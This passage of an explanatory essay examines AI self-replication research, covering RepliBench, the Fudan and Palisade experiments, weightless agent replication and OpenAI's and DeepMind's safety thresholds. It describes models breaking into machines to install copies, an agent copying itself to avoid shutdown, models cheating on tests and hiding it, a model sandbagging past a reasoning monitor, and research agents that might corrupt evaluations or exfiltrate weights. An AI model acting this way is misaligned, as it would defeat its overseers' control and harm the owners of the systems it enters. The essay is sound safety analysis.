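Open models matter too, because anyone can download their weights. Once an open model has the other three abilities, security at its developer cannot prevent it from replicating. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

### Why the four scores do not add up to one

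A reader who sees four scores will naturally want to combine them. Suppose that a model has an 80 per cent chance of success at each of four steps, and that the steps are independent. Its chance of completing all four is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

So a model that scores well on every part would still fail at the whole more often than not. The same calculation with the institute's top scores for 2025 gives 0.80 × 0.84 × 0.46 × 0.70, or about 22 per cent. That number has no real meaning, because the four top scores may belong to different models and each is an average over tasks that a replicating model might never have to do.

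The steps are not independent either. If each of four steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time and nothing else is known, the chance that all four succeed could be anywhere from 20 per cent, if each step fails in a different fifth of the runs, to 80 per cent, if all the steps fail in the same runs.

Some connections between steps would raise the true figure. Installing a copy and keeping it running both require competent server administration, so a model that can do one will often be able to do the other. Other connections would lower the figure, because the way a model completes one step can make later steps harder. A clumsy theft of weights may succeed but alert the developer, who then warns cloud companies and the police. In the test, each task starts afresh with nobody looking for the model. Renting servers with a stolen credit card could also hinder later steps if the card's owner notices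 and the cloud company closes the account a week later.

Retries change the estimate even more. If a model can attempt each step up to three times without penalty, an 80 per cent chance of success per attempt becomes a 99.2 per cent chance per step. Its chance of completing all four steps rises from 41 to about 97 per cent. If a single failure exposes the model, the original 41 per cent is closer to the truth, and may be too high.

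An average can also hide which skills matter. A fault tree distinguishes causes that must occur together from alternatives, which affects how the scores combine. If a model has three ways to make money and a 30 per cent chance with each, its average score is 30 per cent, but its chance of at least one working is 66 per cent, assuming the three are independent. If every route to replication depends on one skill that the model lacks, its overall chance is zero, however well it does on everything else. Passing the identity check looked like such a skill in April 2025, although a model might have been able to avoid the check by buying computing power with cryptocurrency from a careless seller.

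The component scores also contain errors in both directions. The UK AI Security Institute warns that it may be underestimating what models can do, because it often cannot retrain them, does not give them as much computing time as they could use and does not always build software tailored to the task. In its work on cyber tasks, two weeks of concentrated work on a better scaffold raised one model's performance by nearly 10 percentage points. In 2026 the institute found that raising the limits on computing time changed both the measured ability of agents and how fast the most capable models seemed to be improving.

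Cheating could make the scores too high. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute checked five leading models on cyber tasks and found that all five had cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. These were not RepliBench tasks, but if a model can produce the expected result of a replication task without doing the work, a tester who reads only the automated score would not notice.

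### How far the results can be taken

RepliBench tasks are simplified versions of what a model would have to do in the real world, where it would need to complete several actions in sequence without anyone detecting it. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute thought that models were unlikely to succeed under those conditions. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try to do so spontaneously.

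The institute defines self-replication as a model creating copies of itself without an explicit instruction to do so, but in RepliBench it tells the models what to do, so the suite measures how well they follow instructions that would lead to replication. As of December 2025, the institute had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) similarly separates the ability to replicate from the tendency to do so spontaneously, on the grounds that a high success rate at self-replication is not the same as the risk of it.

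An outside review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), graded 19 studies on whether they measured the right thing, covered enough of it and would hold true beyond the laboratory. It found two studies of autonomous replication. RepliBench was weak evidence against the ability and the other study was weak evidence for it, so the review rated the case for autonomous replication "speculative". This rating describes the quality of the evidence and does not mean that replication is unlikely. It covers only models available up to mid-2025, so it cannot settle what models can do now.

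*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats such research as evidence about particular component abilities, not as evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control. That is a fair reading of RepliBench, but it also means that the suite becomes less informative as models improve. Low scores in 2025 supported the claim that models could not yet replicate. Once a model can do nearly every part, its scores no longer support that claim, and they don't show whether the model would succeed against real opposition. RepliBench is therefore most useful as an early warning, while models still lack some of the parts.

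### Copies that nobody tries to remove

RepliBench has almost no bearing on the impact clause of prepotence. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that the consequences of autonomous replication could range from a minor annoyance, like a particularly malignant spam bot, to costly cyberattacks. Neither is comparable in impact to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A model could pass all 86 tasks without being able to use its copies for anything very consequential.

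The suite bears more directly on the unstoppability clause, but it mostly tests how well a model can make new copies. In the earlier calculation, that skill partly determines *a*, the rate at which copies appear. The suite tests little that affects the removal rate, *r*. The persistence tasks come closest, because a well-built network of copies would probably be harder to dismantle, but none of the example tasks in the institute's announcement includes defenders who look for copies and delete them.

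The obstacles in those examples are measures such as encryption and identity checks, which the institute sets up before the model begins. A security team can also respond to what the model does, by changing passwords after a failed break-in, tracing a payment, or leaving one copy running to see which other machines it contacts. A model that builds a working command-and-control system may lose all of it within hours if every copy reports to the same address.

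Testing whether a spreading AI could persist despite humanity's efforts to remove it would be difficult to do responsibly, since a real trial would require letting one spread. Uuk and colleagues suggest that, for the most dangerous abilities, researchers may never get evidence that fully carries over to the real world, because the necessary experiments would be too risky.

Researchers could still test a model against defenders without releasing it. They could give a team a simulated network and an hour's warning, let the model spread through the network, and count the copies still running a week later. The UK AI Security Institute proposed end-to-end tests in realistic security environments for future research, and described its ControlArena project, which simulates conditions inside an AI laboratory, as a first step. A test with defenders could give a first estimate of *r* for a small network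 and a particular team. To test the unstoppability clause, researchers would need the same estimate for the whole world, with everyone helping to remove the copies.

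## Experiments in which AI systems copied themselves

RepliBench tests the parts of replication one at a time. Other researchers have asked AI systems to do the whole job, from finding their own files to starting a working copy. The results have made alarming headlines, but the researchers did much more of the work beforehand in some experiments than in others.

### The Fudan experiments

In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two AI systems had copied themselves without human help. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) describe building agents from two open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. They told each agent to replicate itself as a running instance on the same device, without explaining how. But each agent started in a folder that contained all its components, including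 its weights, its scaffolding and the scripts for starting both.

A trial counted as a success only if the new system was running at the end, worked separately from the original and had the same functions. Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five. Neither model refused in any trial. In three trials, Llama failed to identify what replication involved. One failed attempt ended when an agent shut down its own model while trying to clear a conflict with another program.

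The team first saw an agent copy itself between two computers on a local network, but ran the repeat trials on a single isolated machine for safety. The success rates therefore measure copying within one machine.

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) extended the work to 32 models and ran ten trials on each. The copy now had to run in a separate container, a walled-off environment that behaves much like another computer. Each agent had to request the container from a login service, but the prompt supplied the address and credentials. The researchers deliberately left some necessary software off the installation list, so the agents had to notice what was missing. A trial succeeded if the copied model and its agent program were running in the container at the end and answered a greeting.

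Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. The best two, built on Mistral Large and Qwen 2.5 32B, each succeeded in seven of ten trials, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. A model with only 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a home computer, also succeeded, although Pan and colleagues give its rate as 30 per cent in their results and 10 per cent in their introduction. More capable models generally did better, and none that scored below 39 on LiveBench, a broad test of language models, succeeded.

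The main criticism of experiments like these is that copying files is easy once someone has supplied them. Pan and colleagues reply that replication as they define it is "not a simple copy-and-paste". The agent also has to install missing software, start the copy as a service and make sure that it can take instructions, and the copy could then replicate in turn. The results partly support them, since 21 of the 32 systems never managed to replicate. But their reply doesn't address how much the researchers supplied. A model at a leading developer would have to steal its weights and find chips to run them on, while the Fudan agents started with both.

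The team also suggested that OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had reported little replication ability in their own models, had failed to elicit the models' full abilities. The Fudan trials did not include either company's closed models, so they cannot show whether this is true.

### The Beijing red line

The "red line" in the first paper's title comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from China and the West. At a 2024 meeting in Beijing, the scientists proposed limits that AI development should never cross. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* presents these limits as a way for countries to coordinate, as they did in the Cold War to avert nuclear war. The first limit rules out AI systems that can copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve it and provide assistance. It covers exact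 copies as well as new systems of similar or greater ability. Chinese officials were enthusiastic when the scientists presented the statement to them, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

The limit applies to what a system can do, so an experiment can show that a system has crossed it even if the researchers asked it to copy itself. The Fudan agents crossed it only if supplying the files, the destination and the login doesn't count as assistance, and by that standard almost any competent agent that runs on an open model has crossed it too. The wording also doesn't distinguish a second copy on the same computer from a thousand copies abroad, so crossing the limit is weak evidence that a system is dangerous.

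The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Pan and colleagues quote, proposed forbidding attempts at self-replication, even failed ones, because they reveal unacceptable intent. Trials in which researchers order the copying cannot test for such intent. The Fudan team came closer with a scenario in which Qwen 2.5 72B read a notice that an upgrade would permanently shut it down. Its instructions were to keep the system operating and preserve its processes during the upgrade. The agent copied itself onto another server without being told to. However, the notice gave the risk of self-replication as the reason for the shutdown, and telling an agent to keep a system running is close to asking for a copy.

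*Dive into the Agent Matrix* offers firmer evidence that a model's ability to replicate differs from its inclination to do so. The researchers put 21 models in charge of simulated online services and let them add copies of themselves when demand rose. In one scenario, Qwen 2.5 72B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had the same success rate, replicating in all ten trials, but Qwen made more copies than the job needed every time and Claude never did.

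### Breaking into the next machine

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, removed one form of help, a login for the target machine. In the experiments in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the agent had to break in before it could copy anything.

The researchers made the break-in fairly easy. They built the targets, gave each one a single simple weakness, and left out the monitoring and other defences that a company would normally have. In the prompt, they named the machine to attack and told the agent to put a copy of the model there. Each target had chips powerful enough to run the model. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests while running on the new machine, even if it couldn't attack another machine.

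The headline result was an 81 per cent success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 at installing Qwen, a different model. The researchers used Qwen because Claude's weights are on Anthropic's servers, where the agent could not reach them. None of Claude's runs would count as self-replication under the Fudan definition, which requires the copy to have the same functions as the original. The open models did copy their own weights, but succeeded less often.

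| Model running the agent | Model it copied | Success rate, excluding refusals | Success rate, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% (9 of 124) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% (16 of 59) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% (12 of 36) | 15% (12 of 82) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% (29 of 36) | 72% (29 of 40) |

Palisade excludes refusals from the rates it reports, which is reasonable for a measure of ability. These rates are also a better guide to what an open model could do if misused, because anyone with the weights can train it not to refuse.

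On these soft targets, agents found it harder to move a large model and get it running than to break in, which partly answers the criticism that copying is the easy part. Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in all 37 runs in which it did not refuse, but produced a working copy in only six. Qwen3.5-122B gained control in 64 per cent of such runs and produced a working copy in 19 per cent. Palisade attributes most failures at the copying stage to transfers that timed out and to agents running out of working memory, which better software could fix.

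Palisade also tested whether a copy could make further copies. Starting from saved copies that had worked, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 per cent of runs against a second target and 6 per cent against a third. In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after a single initial prompt. The demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but the success rate can't be estimated from one completed chain.

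Outside experts were less impressed by the break-ins. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" (Landymore, *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*). He thought the result was probably a first, but noted that malicious software has copied itself between computers for decades. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant, was more worried about criminals using such agents than about models roaming the internet (Live Science, *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*). Palisade concedes its targets were easy and says its main contribution is what happens after the break-in.

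### Agents that leave the weights behind

An agent may be able to copy itself without moving any weights. OpenClaw, an open-source program that became popular in early 2026, connects a language model, often a commercial one, to tools and a memory so that the model can work as a long-running personal agent. These agents differ from one another in a few text files that hold their instructions, personality and memory, typically about 50 kilobytes in all for each agent. The Qwen weights in Palisade's experiment took up 119 gigabytes, more than two million times as much.

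Some AI safety researchers argued that such agents could multiply long before any model could steal its own weights. An agent would only have to copy its text files to another server and run the same public program there. The new agent would send its requests to the same commercial model as the old one. If agents altered their files as they spread, the versions best at surviving and copying themselves would become more common.

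Tests that require a model's weights to be copied miss agents that can replicate without copying them. Palisade counted a run as successful only if a copied model was running on the new machine. RepliBench's fault tree includes obtaining the weights among the four abilities replication requires, so a developer could conclude that a model that fails to obtain them cannot replicate, even though agents built on it could. The component scores for renting servers and keeping access to them would still be informative, because these agents need somewhere to run.

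Pan and colleagues left closed models out of the Fudan trials because any copies would still depend on the provider, which could cut them off without knowing where they were running.

Unless the provider was willing to cut off all its customers, it would first have to identify the copies. Their requests would be mixed with those of a huge number of legitimate agents, and a copy that lost one account might open another or switch to a different provider. Each copy would also have to pay for its use of the model, or find someone else to pay, so investigators could also trace the payments.

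A model's provider loses control of an agent that switches to an open model on hardware the agent controls. Early in 2026, open models were still poor at long tasks, so a few companies could probably have stopped most agents of this kind, but that advantage is shrinking. In October 2026, Anthropic published experiments on replication through poorly secured household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. Models with fewer than 30 billion weights could do the separate steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. The open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests that left out some security steps. Anthropic warned that no one could switch off such replicators from a central point.

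### Copying, spreading and resisting removal

Headlines tend to merge the claims that an AI system can copy itself, that it can spread, and that people cannot remove it. Min (2026) covered Palisade's work under the headline *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, which does not mention how easy the machines were to break into. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, went further, telling the Guardian that people would soon be unable to stop a rogue AI because it could copy itself to thousands of computers.

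One working copy is enough to prove that a model can copy itself. The Fudan and Palisade experiments prove this for several open models, on machines that researchers had prepared. Neither shows a closed model copying its own weights.

Spreading also requires new copies to appear faster than people remove the old ones. Palisade built a public simulator that uses its laboratory results to estimate how AI systems would spread in the outside world. In one scenario, Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours. The Decoder explains that the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets, and Palisade calls the result an upper limit. The estimate is also high because, in the laboratory, Claude copied Qwen rather than itself. Qwen succeeds far less often than Claude, so the spread would slow after the first generation.

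Few servers reachable from the internet have chips suited to running these models. Palisade did not test whether an agent could find ones it could break into, which it thinks is probably the main obstacle to spreading. Renting servers is not simple either. According to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian summary of a TechCrunch report, researchers in December 2026 still considered lasting access to servers, and the money to pay for them, major barriers outside the laboratory.

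These experiments did not test whether people could remove the copies, because nobody tried. Palisade's chain ended after three new machines because the researchers stopped it. They argue that removal would be difficult because an agent needs 30 to 60 minutes to make a copy, while organisations take a median of ten days to detect an intruder. That would give the copies a long head start, if they could find enough targets. O'Reilly replies that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network at every step would be extremely conspicuous. Palisade counters that large transfers are routine where people work with AI models, which is also where most of the suitable chips are.

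Software can spread widely without being impossible to remove. In 2021, authorities from eight countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a malicious program that had infected computers around the world. Within a year it was spreading again. Emotet was hard to eliminate, but people could clean any infected machine they found, and most of the world took no part in the operation. To meet the unstoppability clause, an AI system would have to survive even if everyone tried to remove it.

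## OpenAI and Google DeepMind: from replication to automated AI research

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both named replication in their early safety thresholds and removed it in early 2025, before anyone had shown a model breaking into another computer and installing a copy of itself there. They now rely mainly on thresholds for AI research ability.

### Replication in the early frameworks

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, released as a trial version in December 2023, had a category called "model autonomy" with four levels, from low to critical. The ways a model could reach the critical level included surviving and replicating in the outside world, profitably and with minimal human direction, despite strong human countermeasures. They also included copying its own weights out despite strong measures designed to prevent this. The category also covered AI research, among other abilities.

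The critical level depended on how fast people could remove copies as well as how fast the model could make them, because it mentioned countermeasures. None of the replication experiments described so far tested removal. A model could reach the level without being unstoppable, since it might survive the countermeasures of one company or government but not those of everyone on Earth. The level also set no minimum for how much the copies had to change the world.

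Google DeepMind began by testing for what its researchers called self-proliferation. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) gave agents built on Gemini 1.0 tasks such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet and installing an open-source language model on a rented server. The agents did not complete most of the tasks from start to finish, so the researchers also recorded which milestones an agent reached within each task and estimated how many bits of information a human expert had to supply for it to finish. Choosing between two options for the agent supplies one bit, and choosing among eight supplies three. An agent that needs a few bits is much closer to working alone than one that needs hundreds, although both would fail a pass-or-fail test.

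Two months later, Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework, which called its thresholds "critical capability levels". A model reached the autonomy level if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run and sustain more copies of itself on hardware it rented. This definition was close to METR's original idea of replication. It did not mention countermeasures, so a model could reach the level even if the authorities could easily shut down every copy. From the start, the framework also had two separate levels for machine-learning research. A model reached the lower one if it could roughly triple the pace of algorithmic progress at a leading developer, and the higher one if it could automate the whole research process.

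### Why OpenAI stopped tracking replication

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced the trial version in April 2025, divides the old autonomy category into three: AI self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation. Of these, only self-improvement became a "tracked category", alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. Tracked categories have High and Critical thresholds, and OpenAI tests for them before each major release. The other two became "research categories", for which OpenAI promises to develop better tests and a clearer account of the danger but sets no thresholds.

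To become a tracked category, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria:

- plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm;
- measurable: it can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm;
- severe: thousands of people would die or suffer grave injuries, or the economic damage would run to hundreds of billions of dollars;
- net new: nobody could have caused the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021;
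- instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or could no longer prevent it because no feasible remedy exists.

The last criterion resembles the unstoppability clause but is much easier to meet. An explosion that is over in a second qualifies as instantaneous, even though nothing unstoppable follows it. The severity minimum is also far below what the impact clause requires.

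OpenAI does not say which criterion replication failed. Its stated reason is that the threat models for replication and long-range autonomy, the accounts of how they would lead to harm, were not yet mature enough. It also describes research categories in general as areas that either need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously or pose no direct risk by themselves. Replication as OpenAI defines it does pose a direct risk, so it most likely failed on measurability. It could also have failed on plausibility, because an immature threat model does not show clearly how harm would occur.

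For self-improvement, by contrast, OpenAI called the risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. It was concerned about a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities with consequences that would be hard to predict. It also conceded that the acceleration would be hard to track, which makes self-improvement a strange choice on grounds of measurability.

The judgement about replication was defensible at the time. RepliBench came out the same month, but it mostly measures whether a model can perform the steps of replication, and under OpenAI's criterion, tests should track potential harm. METR had also given rogue replication lower priority five months earlier.

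OpenAI's definition also narrowed the research category. It includes surviving, replicating, resisting shutdown, acquiring resources and committing crimes that together cause severe harm, whether or not a person gave the order. But it excludes models that do this using abilities from a tracked category, so a model that spreads by hacking, as the agents in Palisade's experiments did, falls under the cybersecurity threshold. That leaves models that pay for the machines they spread to, and METR thought such models would have difficulty renting chips.

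Splitting the danger up like this could miss a model that is moderately good at hacking and fraud and competent at server administration, a combination that might let it persist where none of the three skills would alone. The 2023 category would have covered that combination. OpenAI said its next step, if the evidence warranted it, would be to make replication a tracked category, but in September 2026 it was still assessing its new flagship model in the same three categories.

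OpenAI also removed persuasion, the 2023 framework's closest equivalent to Critch and Krueger's social acumen. It announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead handle persuasion through usage policies and misuse investigations. Of the three abilities that Critch and Krueger thought might be enough for prepotence, the updated framework has a threshold only for technological autonomy, and that threshold covers only AI research.

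### High and Critical self-improvement

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. OpenAI treats this as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and as a deadline for the safety and security work it would need before a model reaches the Critical threshold. The only specific safeguard listed for High is stronger security.

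Critical means that a model can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research and development. Either of two indicators is enough:

- the leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent;
- the lagging indicator is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.

OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from its model o1 to its successor o3. At the Critical pace, a step of that size would take about four weeks, which implies a 2024 baseline of about 20 weeks. OpenAI worries that new abilities and risks would then emerge faster than its oversight could identify and deal with them, and that people could lose control of the system.

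If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt development, but only until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, so the halt could be short. GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in 2026, and OpenAI released it after strengthening its safeguards.

The change from replication to research makes some sense for prepotence, because even METR's large rogue population would fall far short of the impact clause, while AI that greatly speeds up AI research could plausibly lead to systems that satisfy it. But a research threshold reveals little about whether people could stop the resulting systems. For example, a developer can switch off a superhuman AI research scientist that runs only on the developer's machines.

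### How OpenAI tests for self-improvement

According to OpenAI, none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached High. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did not reach it either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes five tests, which replaced older ones that models had nearly mastered or that contained unsolvable problems.

| Test | What the model has to do | How the test is scored |
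|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find the causes of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, which took experienced researchers hours to days to solve | Share of bugs solved |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level programs for OpenAI's own chips | Correctness, and speed compared with a baseline |
| NanoGPT | Reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set level on one H100 chip | Share of the baseline training time eliminated |
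| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small open model on a given task within five hours, on one H100 | 0 for no improvement, 1 for matching the developer's own tuned version |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning competition problems | Rank among a set of strong reference solutions |

GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05 per cent on the debugging test, or 32 of the 41 bugs. This was higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's score but below the level OpenAI had chosen to indicate High capability. OpenAI thinks debugging may be an early sign of growing research ability, because many bugs can be found by searching through a lot of information without building new infrastructure. Better debugging could also speed up research considerably, since bugs waste computing power and make ideas slower to test.

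The NanoGPT score is the percentage by which the tested model reduces the time needed to train a small language model, so a score of 50 per cent means that it halved the time. The best human solution scores 72.38 per cent, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, but OpenAI cautions that tuning a small training run does not demonstrate an ability to design and operate one at the frontier. On PostTrainBench Lite, another language model checks each attempt for cheating, such as training on the test questions, and gives a score of zero to any attempt that cheated.

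All five tests give the model a clear goal and a score to work towards. Much of research is deciding which goals are worth pursuing, and a model could do very well on these tests while being poor at deciding this. The tests also measure how well a model works alone, whereas the High threshold concerns how much it helps human researchers.

Eleven weeks later, on 17 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it High for self-improvement, while the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below the threshold (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). Astra was the first model OpenAI had released to the public at that level. OpenAI used the same five tests but split them into two stages, with debugging and chip programming in the first and the other three in the second. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the jump on NanoGPT huge. He thinks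 there are too few tests to give a full picture, but that they are adequate when combined with what OpenAI's staff learn from using the model.

That experience supports the rating. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes a survey in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The question closely follows the definition of High, but it measures the researchers' preference, not how much more they got done, and the sample is small.

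A low score on the tests would be reassuring only if the model had not deliberately underperformed. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform and hide it, then had a monitor read the model's written reasoning. On a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, the monitor caught fewer than 11 per cent of the questions that the model had failed on purpose, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a software-engineering test that OpenAI had earlier used to assess self-improvement, the monitor caught none. Because OpenAI had ordered the deception, these results are not evidence that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on its own initiative, but OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did.

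OpenAI has meanwhile come to consider escape again, this time as a risk of automated AI research. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI describes how a model doing AI research could cause severe harm by corrupting evaluation results, training data or research software in ways that look like ordinary work. This would undermine the safety of later models. Research agents may also have chances to obtain passwords or model weights. A developer that hands its research to AI agents has to give them access to much of what they would need to exfiltrate themselves.

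### Does the Critical level come too late?

In May 2026 a critic argued that OpenAI's Critical threshold would trip only after it had ceased to be useful. The argument rests mainly on the lagging indicator. "Several months" has no definition, but suppose that it means seven. At five times the 2024 rate:

5 × 7 months = 35 months

So the indicator would trip after nearly three years' worth of progress at the 2024 rate. At five times that rate, three months would bring 15 months' worth of progress, and a year would bring five years' worth. For comparison, the failures in METR's first replication tests came about three years before the successes in Palisade's experiments.

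The calculation is generous to OpenAI, because it assumes that progress jumps from the normal rate to five times that rate overnight. If progress instead sped up steadily over a year, the average rate in that year would be three times normal, which would add 36 months' worth of progress before the seven months begin. The indicator would then trip after 19 months, with 71 months' worth of progress, or almost six years' worth, already made. The calculation also assumes that progress never exceeds five times the 2024 rate, which would be surprising if AI were doing the research.

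OpenAI's choice of five is also high by the standards of other developers. Anthropic's threshold uses a doubling.

Requiring sustained acceleration would reduce false alarms. Companies release models at irregular intervals, and two good releases close together could look like a fivefold acceleration for a few weeks. But when the danger is a loss of control, waiting may delay the alarm until a pause in development can no longer help, whereas a false alarm would lead only to an unnecessary pause.

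The strongest reply to the criticism is that OpenAI would not have to wait for the lagging indicator. A superhuman research-scientist agent meets the definition of Critical even if progress has not yet accelerated. OpenAI also says that models it forecasts will reach Critical need extra safeguards during development, and that it will begin work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold. If OpenAI applied these rules strictly, the three years of progress would not happen without safeguards.

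The reply is only as good as the leading indicator, which is four words long. OpenAI does not say which tasks the agent must do, whether it has to surpass a typical scientist, the best one or a whole team, or how often it has to succeed. Models may surpass the best humans at debugging years before they surpass them at choosing research questions, so people at OpenAI could disagree in good faith about whether the agent exists. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) list tests for Critical capability in biology and cybersecurity, but only for High capability in self-improvement. The indicator also gives less warning than its name suggests, because it is met only once the company has a system that can do AI research better than people can.

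The lagging indicator is also hard to measure. OpenAI gives one example of a generational improvement and no method for deciding whether a later improvement is equivalent. Even the best-studied trends are uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates how long it takes for the computing power needed to train an equally good model to halve, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Because the slow end of that range is about three times the fast end, a fivefold acceleration would eventually be noticeable, but not quickly.

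Recent figures suggest that OpenAI is far from meeting the lagging indicator. Its internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's figure is about 17 per cent higher. The comparison is rough, because the two figures cover different periods and neither uses the 2024 rate as its baseline, but the difference is far smaller than a factor of five.

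The agents' ability is rising faster than the index. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026 their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on those that take four to eight hours. Performance was very uneven, at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Some of the rise may reflect changes in what researchers choose to delegate.

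Agents still contributed few of the main ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. Some who worked on the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

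The vagueness of the leading indicator will soon matter in practice. OpenAI reached its goal of an automated "research intern" in September 2026 and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI also says that it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely. It may therefore be working towards a system that should halt development under its own framework, and it will decide for itself whether the system meets the framework's description.

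Nobody outside OpenAI checks that decision. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the non-profit SecureBio assessed biological abilities and the security company Irregular assessed hacking abilities, but it reports no outside assessment of self-improvement. METR considered AI research acceleration when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but it used its own standard instead of OpenAI's. The critic proposed letting an independent body make the decision, and halting development once a model's time horizon, as METR measures it, reached two months of human work. The critic admitted that two months is arbitrary, but an outsider could at least tell when a model had crossed that threshold.

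OpenAI can also relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It would have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These are real conditions, but OpenAI assesses most of them itself. The rule makes some sense for biological weapons advice, where one careful company achieves little if people can get the same advice elsewhere. It makes less sense for self-improvement, because each additional company racing through automated research adds another chance of losing control.

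### OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has different thresholds and comes closer to the unstoppability clause. It serves as both the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and the public summary of the one that the EU's Code of Practice requires. It covers any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident, a far lower bar than the Preparedness Framework's thousands of casualties.

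OpenAI defines loss of control as people's inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This includes a model evading its developer's or user's controls, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. There are three tiers.

| Tier | Ability | Evasion of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but not as well as an expert | Deceives only in narrow situations, when heavily prompted |
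| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks, with some weaknesses | Reliably evades many methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring can no longer reliably detect evasion of human control or rule it out |

One example for tier 3 is a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". This is nearly the same as the critical level from December 2023, which OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. It is now an illustration instead of a threshold, and OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. The tiers also have no fixed consequences. OpenAI uses them to judge whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable, and it does not deploy a model if it is not.

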